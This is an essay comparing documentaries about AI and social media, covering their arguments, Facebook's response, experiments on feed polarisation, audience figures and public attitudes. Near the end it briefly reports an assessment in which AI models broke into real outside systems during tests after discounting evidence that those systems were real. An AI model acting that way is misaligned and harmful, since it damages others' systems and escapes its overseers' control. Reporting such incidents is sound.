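Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who left a hedge fund and became a critic of such systems, sums up the problem as "powerful people scoring powerless people". In *iHuman*, Hessen Schei's interviewees say much the same about predictive policing, but she doesn't interview anyone the police had singled out.

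Kantayya is less convincing on China. One of her interviewees says that Americans are scored all the time too, and that the key difference is that "China's transparent about it". In *iHuman*, someone describing the same social credit system says almost the opposite, that some people discover their bad rating only when they try to buy a plane ticket or enrol a child in school, and have no way to challenge it, according to the transcript in Piroddi. Kantayya's own scenes also count against the comparison, because the Houston teachers could go to court and the Brooklyn tenants could organise against their landlord.

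### How a feed holds attention

Kantayya and Orlowski both bring up an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million users during the 2010 US elections. Some users saw a message about election day, and others saw the same message with small pictures of friends who had voted. About 300,000 more people voted because of the pictures. In *Coded Bias* an interviewee warns that Facebook could swing a close election this way without anyone noticing. In *The Social Dilemma* Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, speaks of "subliminal cues", although users could plainly see the message and the pictures. The effect was small, about half a percent of the users, and it changed whether people voted rather than whom they supported. But half a percent could decide a close election if a company showed the pictures only to one party's voters.

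Orlowski had made the environmental films *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*, according to WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy* (2020). His argument about social media goes well beyond turnout and starts with the attention economy, as the transcript from Scraps from the Loft (2020) shows. A company records what each person looks at and for how long, builds a model that predicts what will keep that person watching, and constantly tests small changes on its users. Tim Kendall, formerly Facebook's director of monetisation, recalls colleagues talking about user growth and advertising as dials that Mark Zuckerberg could turn. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks "attention" is too mild a word for what advertisers buy. He says the product is a "gradual, slight, imperceptible change" in how people behave and think.

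The most persuasive examples are small. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine, because the user never knows whether there will be a reward. When a friend tags someone in a photograph, the email notification leaves out the photograph, so the person has to open Facebook to see it. Orlowski told Sharon Waxman, in TheWrap's *Facebook Criticizes Netflix Doc 'The Social Dilemma' for 'Distorted View'*, that he didn't much mind whether people called this addiction, but cared that the designers had set out to bring people back.

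Orlowski argues that the larger harm comes from giving everyone a different feed, because people lose a shared set of facts and can't understand how the other side could be so stupid. Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations, says polarisation is "extremely efficient at keeping people online".

Harris says that people wait for the moment when technology surpasses human strengths and overlook the much earlier moment when it overwhelms human weaknesses. This is a good reply to Paine's film, where the trouble mostly begins with machines cleverer than their makers. But the dials Kendall describes suggest that somebody still controlled the feeds, which puts Orlowski closer to Hessen Schei's worry about power than Harris's phrase "checkmate on humanity" implies.

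Orlowski's argument that social media harms mental health rests mainly on timing. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt says that hospital admissions for self-harm in the United States rose by 62% among older teenage girls and by 189% among girls aged about ten to fourteen. He says the increases began soon after 2010, when social media was reaching middle schools. That timing is consistent with Orlowski's argument, but Haidt doesn't rule out other causes in the film.

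### Former employees and an acted family

Most of the people Orlowski interviews used to work for the companies they criticise, and the film's official site, The Social Dilemma, lists their former jobs. Justin Rosenstein helped invent Facebook's like button. Joe Toscano, who left Google over ethical concerns, spent eight months talking to lawyers before he spoke on camera. People like this know what the designers intended, and they have little to gain from making their own work look bad. Kendall admits that when he was president of Pinterest, he used to hide in the pantry with his phone while his children wanted his attention.

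Asked what worries him most in the short term, Kendall answers "civil war". His years of selling advertisements give him no special authority on that, because someone can know how a feature works without knowing what it does to a country.

Some critics complained that Orlowski favoured repentant insiders over people who had been warning about these companies for years. The transcript largely supports this. Harris speaks in almost every sequence, O'Neil three times, and the civil rights lawyer Rashida Richardson only once. O'Neil makes a version of the complaint on screen when she objects to letting technologists frame fake news as a problem they are equipped to solve. The criticism applies less to Zuboff and Lanier, who had both written critical books before the film and get plenty of time in it.

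Actors play the film's central family, and Vincent Kartheiser of *Mad Men* plays the AI, according to The National Interest's *Facebook Strikes Back Against Netflix's 'The Social Dilemma'*. The mother locks everyone's phones in a timed kitchen safe before dinner, and her younger daughter smashes it open. Her son Ben bets that he can do without his phone for a week. From a control room, the AI lures him back with news of his ex-girlfriend, sells his attention to advertisers for a few cents a time, and steers him to videos from an invented movement called the Extreme Center. He ends up at a rally where the police order him to the ground.

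These scenes explain an advertising auction more clearly than any of the interviews, but the film relies on them too much to make its argument. Orlowski has real examples of people who believed what they found online, including the gunman who went to a Washington pizzeria to free children he wrongly believed were held there. But the only person viewers follow from a feed to political extremism is Ben, a fictional character. The AI played by Kartheiser also cheers and looks worried, which makes the software seem to have a mind of its own, although Rosenstein says in the same film that talking about "an AI" is just a metaphor.

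### Facebook's seven objections

Facebook's *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020) accuses the film of burying "the substance in sensationalism" and replies under seven headings. Its best evidence on addiction is a 2018 change to the News Feed that favoured posts from friends over viral videos and cut the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. The change shows that the company would sometimes accept less use, but it doesn't prove Facebook's claim that its teams had no reason to increase use in general.

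Facebook insists that its advertising business doesn't sell anyone's information. Aza Raskin, one of the former insiders in Orlowski's film, agrees. He says Facebook would rather keep the data and use it to predict what people will do. Facebook also points out that Netflix used an algorithm to recommend *The Social Dilemma* to its own customers. The point is fair, but Netflix made its money from subscriptions at the time, so it had less reason to keep people watching longer.

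The complaint about witnesses is stronger. Facebook says that Orlowski relied on people who hadn't worked on the inside for many years. Sandy Parakilas, for example, worked at Facebook in 2011 and 2012. The company also says that Orlowski left out what it had done since 2016, including removing more than 100 networks of fake or coordinated accounts. Nobody who still worked at one of the companies was interviewed about the charges, and no outside expert in the film disputes them.

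Facebook responds that polarisation existed long before social media, and that most posts are everyday news from friends and family. Both points can be true even if the feed makes polarisation worse. In the same response, Facebook says it reduces content that "could drive polarization".

### Testing whether feeds polarise people

Interviewees in *iHuman* also blame feeds for polarisation, though one says only that algorithms "partially" push it. Researchers have since tested the idea on real users.

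The largest test took place during the 2020 US election, in collaboration with Facebook's parent company, Meta. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. For three months, a random group of them saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They spent much less time on the platforms, so Orlowski's witnesses were right that the algorithm holds attention. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

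This counts strongly against the idea that switching off the algorithm would quickly calm people down. But the participants had used algorithmic feeds before the experiment, perhaps for years, and any damage might already have been done. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied 4,965 active American users of X in 2023. The algorithmic feed made users' political views more conservative, and the effect lasted after they went back to a chronological feed, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. The researchers suspected that a person's first exposure to an algorithm permanently changes their behaviour, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). That could be why turning it off in 2020 had no effect. However, X in 2023 was a different platform from Facebook in 2020, and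 a general shift to the right is different from two sides growing further apart.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, thought earlier experiments were too imprecise because reordering a whole feed changes many things at once. Their study, which *Science* published in 2025, targeted only posts that express hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of such attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, and marked any post that showed at least four. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension either pushed the marked posts far down the feed or added more of them, while control groups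 kept their ordinary feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group at the end, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of growth in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than about two points out of 100 does, and the intervals include effects close to zero. The surveys also don't show whether the change would last or build up. In separate surveys inside the feed, anger changed by about five points, but this effect had faded by the end of the study.

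Orlowski was right that what a feed shows people can affect how they feel about their opponents. The experiment gives less support to Chaslot's point about profit. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, and hiding the hostile ones had no clear effect on how much people used X. If that held over a longer period and for more people, a company could hide hostile posts without losing much money, and the business model would be a weaker excuse than Orlowski's witnesses suggest.

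### Whose expertise counts

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci appears in both *iHuman* and *Coded Bias*, and O'Neil appears in both *Coded Bias* and *The Social Dilemma*. But the directors differ on who counts as an expert. Hessen Schei interviews the scientists building AI and the lawyers and journalists watching them, while Orlowski interviews people who built the feeds and regret it. Kantayya relies on researchers, most of them women, who found the faults from outside. She gives similar authority to a teacher, Mr Santos, and a group of tenants, because they have lived with a bad score or a camera at the door. Orlowski instead uses an actor to portray someone affected by the feeds.

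In her closing remarks in *Coded Bias*, which the psychologist Foster quotes in a review, Tufekci worries about machines that always obey people, whereas Paine's experts worry that a machine might one day disobey. She talks about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw signs of an American nuclear attack and did not pass them on. An automated system would have retaliated, as programmed.

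*Coded Bias* deals almost entirely with harm that has already happened. *The Social Dilemma* also starts with present harm, but its interviewees soon move on to the collapse of democracy, and one of them, Jaron Lanier, predicts that civilisation will last only about 20 more years if nothing changes. *iHuman* covers both the present and the distant future.

The films' speakers also propose different remedies. Hessen Schei's want international governance, while Orlowski's propose a wider range. Zuboff would outlaw markets in predictions about people, Toscano would tax companies on the data they hold, and Harris wants humane design. Over the credits, they advise viewers to turn off notifications and keep children off social media until high school. Chaslot recommends browser extensions that remove recommendations, and laughs when the interviewer points out that he is helping people undo his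 own work. The advice to viewers is easy to follow, but it leaves the companies' incentives largely unchanged.

In Stanford HAI's *Coded Bias* (2020), Kantayya said she wanted transparency guidelines and laws to balance the power of big technology companies. In The Next Web's *Coded Bias director Shalini Kantayya* (2021), she said that "data rights are civil rights". Her film has the most concrete proposal of the three, O'Neil's "FDA for algorithms", named after the American agency that approves medicines. A company would have to show that its software was fair and legal before using it to make decisions about someone's freedom, job or money. The film also shows San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland banning public authorities from using face recognition. Campaigners won these bans partly because people can see a camera and object to it. Few people know when a hidden score has kept them from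 getting a loan or a job interview, which is why O'Neil wants someone to check the software first.

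## Who saw the films and whether they changed minds

*The Social Dilemma* almost certainly had the largest audience of the four films. Its lead is hard to estimate because the available figures measure different things and mostly come from people who wanted a high number. It is even harder to know whether any of the films changed viewers' minds.

### A free weekend, a school lesson and Netflix

Elon Musk paid for a free stream of *Do You Trust This Computer?* BroadwayWorld published the announcement in April 2018, the day after the premiere. Anyone could watch the film on its website from midnight on Thursday to midnight on Saturday, while it played at one cinema in Los Angeles. After that, people had to rent or buy it. Musk said he wanted many people to see it because the subject would affect their lives in ways they couldn't imagine. He is one of the film's main speakers, so he was paying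 to spread his own warning. The announcement has no viewing figure because it came out before the stream began.

*iHuman* reached its audience more slowly, through festivals and broadcasters, then classrooms and conferences. The OECD AI Policy Observatory, which advises mostly wealthy countries on AI policy, hosted an online debate about it with clips from the film. Hessen Schei joined Paul Nemitz of the European Commission, Julie Brill of Microsoft, who had been a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer-protection and competition agency), and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Andrew Wyckoff and Karine Perset of the OECD also took part. A few hundred viewers like these could matter more to AI policy than a much larger audience at home. But the OECD attached its usual disclaimer that the opinions were not necessarily its own, and hosting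 the debate did not commit it to any action.

Norwegian pupils can study the film through NDLA, a publisher of free digital teaching material for upper secondary schools. It asks them to discuss whether people control their technology or the reverse, and whether human workers are becoming superfluous. They then write about whether technology will harm or benefit mankind. None of these tasks mentions surveillance, Google or the police, so a class could complete them without discussing Hessen Schei's main worry, which is who owns AI. A research task on the Luddites comes closest to it, because these English textile workers, who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution, objected less to machinery than to employers who used it to cut their wages.

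*The Social Dilemma* came out on Netflix in September 2020, during the pandemic. *The dilemma*, on the film's official site, claims 38 million viewers in the first four weeks. Netflix's figure was 38 million households, and at the time it counted a household once someone there had watched for two minutes. The number of people who finished the film could therefore be well below 38 million, or above it if whole families watched together. Barnet and Bossio (2020) reported in *Netflix’s The Social Dilemma highlights the problem with social media* that the film was also in Netflix Australia's top ten.

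The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* later gave a figure of more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries for *The Social Dilemma*. Tristan Harris, the film's most prominent speaker, co-founded the non-profit, which had worked with the director, Jeff Orlowski, on the film since 2018. The 100 million is plausible after five years. Netflix operates in roughly 190 countries, so that number describes where people could have watched the film.

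*Coded Bias* also reached Netflix, in April 2021, shortly after PBS broadcast it. That doesn't mean it drew a similar audience, and Kantayya had neither Musk's money nor an organisation like Harris's behind her.

### The Guardian's short film about Sutskever

Part of *iHuman* reached a new audience four years after the premiere. The Guardian's *Ilya* (2023), a short film made entirely from Hessen Schei's interviews with Ilya Sutskever, went up on YouTube on 2 November 2023. She recorded the interviews between 2016 and 2019, according to News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023), a lesson for people learning English. By May 2024 the short had 650,823 views.

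Sutskever said nothing new in the short, but it came out a year after ChatGPT, on the second day of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Two weeks later OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within days. One commenter under the video had come to learn more about Sutskever because of the firing.

Another commenter had watched the short "like 15 times", and YouTube counts plays rather than people. Viewers praised Sutskever's comparison of humans to animals and his phrase about "infinitely stable dictatorships", and their comments suggest that these made the strongest impression of Hessen Schei's ideas. People who saw only the short missed the material on Project Maven and Xinjiang, where her evidence is stronger.

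### Lawsuits, bans and deleted accounts

In 2023, 42 state attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly designed addictive features that harm children. The Center for Humane Technology says they directly cited *The Social Dilemma* as a catalyst. It also credits the film with school bans on social media and with helping to prompt a large group of lawsuits against Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap. Its list of activist groups that it says the film set in motion ends with "TK", an editor's mark for text still to come, which is a reason for caution about its other claims.

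The attorneys general had a more direct reason to act than the film. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal research on Instagram and teenagers, and a group of states announced an investigation within months. The film may well have been useful to them, since a film can make such a case more popular with voters.

The dates also make it hard to credit *Coded Bias* with the best-known restrictions on face recognition. The city bans shown in the film came before it, in 2019. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. Both companies acted within weeks of the murder of George Floyd and months before the film's general release. The research by Joy Buolamwini that Kantayya filmed probably influenced both companies, but it had been public since 2018.

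Whether viewers quit or paused social media is also uncertain. News reports in 2020 alleged that many had done so after *The Social Dilemma*, and Facebook declined to tell CNBC whether it was losing users. Even sincere intentions might not have lasted. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports three randomised experiments with a film designed to change behaviour. In one, the share of participants who intended to eat less meat and other animal products rose from 20% to 68%. In another, where the researchers took more care to stop people from giving the answer they thought was wanted, viewers' reported consumption 12 days later was only a third of an ounce a week lower than non-viewers'. The 95% confidence interval ran from about six ounces less to five and a half ounces more.

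Giving up meat is different from giving up Instagram, and a documentary might change someone's vote or opinion without changing a habit. But asking viewers about their plans right after Orlowski's film would probably have overestimated its effect. A better test would be to show it to a random half of a group and question everyone again weeks later.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics have long suspected that films like Paine's do harm by making people worry about extinction and stop caring about biased software and lost jobs. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a version of this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. If they are right, *Do You Trust This Computer?* and the last part of *iHuman* make viewers care less about the problems *Coded Bias* covers.

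*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, except for a control group, which read none. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups.

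Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the average effect of the headlines about existential risk.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
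| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, because with this many a few will look significant by chance. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the February figure in the second are clearly different from zero. The only result that supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June with a larger sample. In every group, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

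This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that hearing about extinction leaves people with less concern for anything else. It is harder to apply to documentaries. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while a film has an hour and a half of faces, music and *Terminator* clips, and might have a stronger effect in either direction. Unlike film viewers, the participants didn't choose what they saw. Each group also read about only one kind of danger, while *iHuman* covers predictive policing and superintelligence in the same argument.

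The experiment also doesn't test what happens to institutions. Even if each reader can worry about two things at once, a newspaper has limited space and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

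Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture themselves in the story. In their message tests with 1,063 respondents, concern rose more readily over jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a practical interest in which messages work but also a reason to get the answer right. If they are right, Kantayya's and Orlowski's subjects are more persuasive than Paine's, even if his is more frightening.

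### Public concern before and after ChatGPT

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025.

All four films had been out for at least two years when the jump came. Millions of people had just tried ChatGPT, and newspapers were publishing many warnings from the scientists who had built such systems. The films might have prepared some viewers to take those warnings seriously, but a national average can't show this. People who choose to watch a documentary about the dangers of AI are likely to be more worried than others already, so a survey that found viewers more concerned would not show that the film was the cause.

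### Two films at Sundance

In January 2026, two documentaries with opposite views of the problem premiered a day apart at the Sundance Film Festival. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows Roher, who is expecting his first child and wants to know what kind of world the child will live in. He talks to people who fear extinction, then to optimists after his wife asks him to find some hope, and eventually to the heads of the leading companies. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (Tallerico, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Mark Zuckerberg declined an interview, and Musk agreed to one but never turned up.

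Much of Roher's film continues the earlier ones. Harris returns and claims that some of his friends who work on AI risk don't expect their children to see high school. Sutskever also appears, and one speaker again compares humanity to ants in the path of a motorway. Davis Coombe, who edited *The Social Dilemma*, was one of the editors. Tallerico liked Roher's curiosity but thought he let the optimists promise tutors and doctors for everyone without asking who could afford them. Hessen Schei had asked roughly the same question, and it's surprising that a film with so much access to the industry's owners spent so little time on it.

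Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* is almost entirely about power. She became interested in the subject when OpenAI invited her and other artists to test Sora, its video generator. She found the results racist and sexist, and thought the company was uninterested. Her film goes back to the eugenicists of the 19th and early 20th centuries, who ranked people by race, class and disability and helped to found modern statistics, on which machine learning is built. Dan McQuillan, one of her interviewees, argues in Goldsmiths' *AI’s deep political project revealed in new documentary* that today's systems do the same when they turn people into data and produce scores that are used to justify unequal treatment. He says "the problem is AI itself" and regards promises of ethical or well-regulated AI as comforting stories that help the industry grow.

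McQuillan's argument goes further than *Coded Bias*, whose speakers want an agency to test algorithms before anyone uses them. The history is real but isn't enough to prove the whole argument, because bad people have founded useful sciences. A program that finds tumours doesn't become eugenic just because early statisticians were eugenicists. The argument is strongest for software that scores people for the police, border guards or welfare offices, where the ranking determines how an official treats someone.

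Bender gave interviews for both films and disliked the first. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026), she says she took part in *The AI Doc* because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience. She and Muldowney found that he instead let himself be swayed by extreme opinions and checked none of them. One speaker says AI can generate pictures "from scratch", although the systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another says AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. Muldowney and Bender also noticed that some conversations presented as happening later include clips from interviews the film had already shown, so Roher's journey from fear to understanding is partly a product of the editing.

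These are fair criticisms of a documentary whose festival introduction praised its "informational integrity". They are less convincing when they treat the favourable reaction of the companies' publicists as evidence that the film lacks credibility, since a publicist might like an accurate film too. They also dismiss as imaginary the machines that both optimists and pessimists expect, and that is now harder to defend. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests, after discounting evidence that the systems were real. These incidents were far from extinction, but they were real, if brief, losses of control over an AI system.

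In October, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher said he was "really scared" and struggled to keep what he had learned separate from the rest of his life. Harris, interviewed with him, described AI development as an arms race that will change only when "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to the others. If he is right, it makes sense to put the heads of the companies on screen, since they must come to share that fear, but this doesn't justify leaving their colleagues' factual claims unchecked.

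The campaign around *The AI Doc* is broader than Bender's description of the film suggests. The Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide and seven principles, including safety tests before release, liability for companies, protection of meaningful work, international limits and a better balance of power. The campaign's allies apparently support the same demands even though they disagree about where the danger lies. They include the Center for AI Safety, which is concerned with extinction, Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, and a group of engaged Buddhists.

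*The AI Doc* took about $1.3 million in cinemas, which probably means a little over 100,000 tickets. When it reached Netflix in September, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it and asked readers to share it with five others. That number is a potential audience. One of the first readers to reply, from Australia, couldn't find the film on Amazon Prime or get the YouTube link to work. *Ghost in the Machine* went to *Independent Lens*, the PBS series that had also shown *Coded Bias*.

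### The favourable film that Google paid for

None of the critical films comes close to the reported audience of *The Thinking Game*, Greg Kohs's portrait of Hassabis and Google DeepMind. Google put it on YouTube for free in November 2025 to mark five years of AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. By January the film had nearly 300 million views, according to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), more than 400 times as many as the Guardian's short about Sutskever had in its first six months.

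Google funded *The Thinking Game*, holds the copyright and owns YouTube. Views on YouTube are plays, as with the Sutskever short, and can include plays of a video as an advertisement, so the number of people who watched all 83 minutes must be far smaller than the view count. The Express Tribune concedes that the portrait is "undeniably flattering" but argues that critics who call it advertising miss the point, because it shows how scientists actually work. A film can show that and still be good publicity. Anyone who thinks *The Social Dilemma* turned the public against technology because so many households watched it should also expect *The Thinking Game* to have won many of them back.

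Kohs began working with DeepMind about a decade ago, when Hassabis asked him how to document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project. In Paine's film, Stuart Russell had used the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction as a warning.
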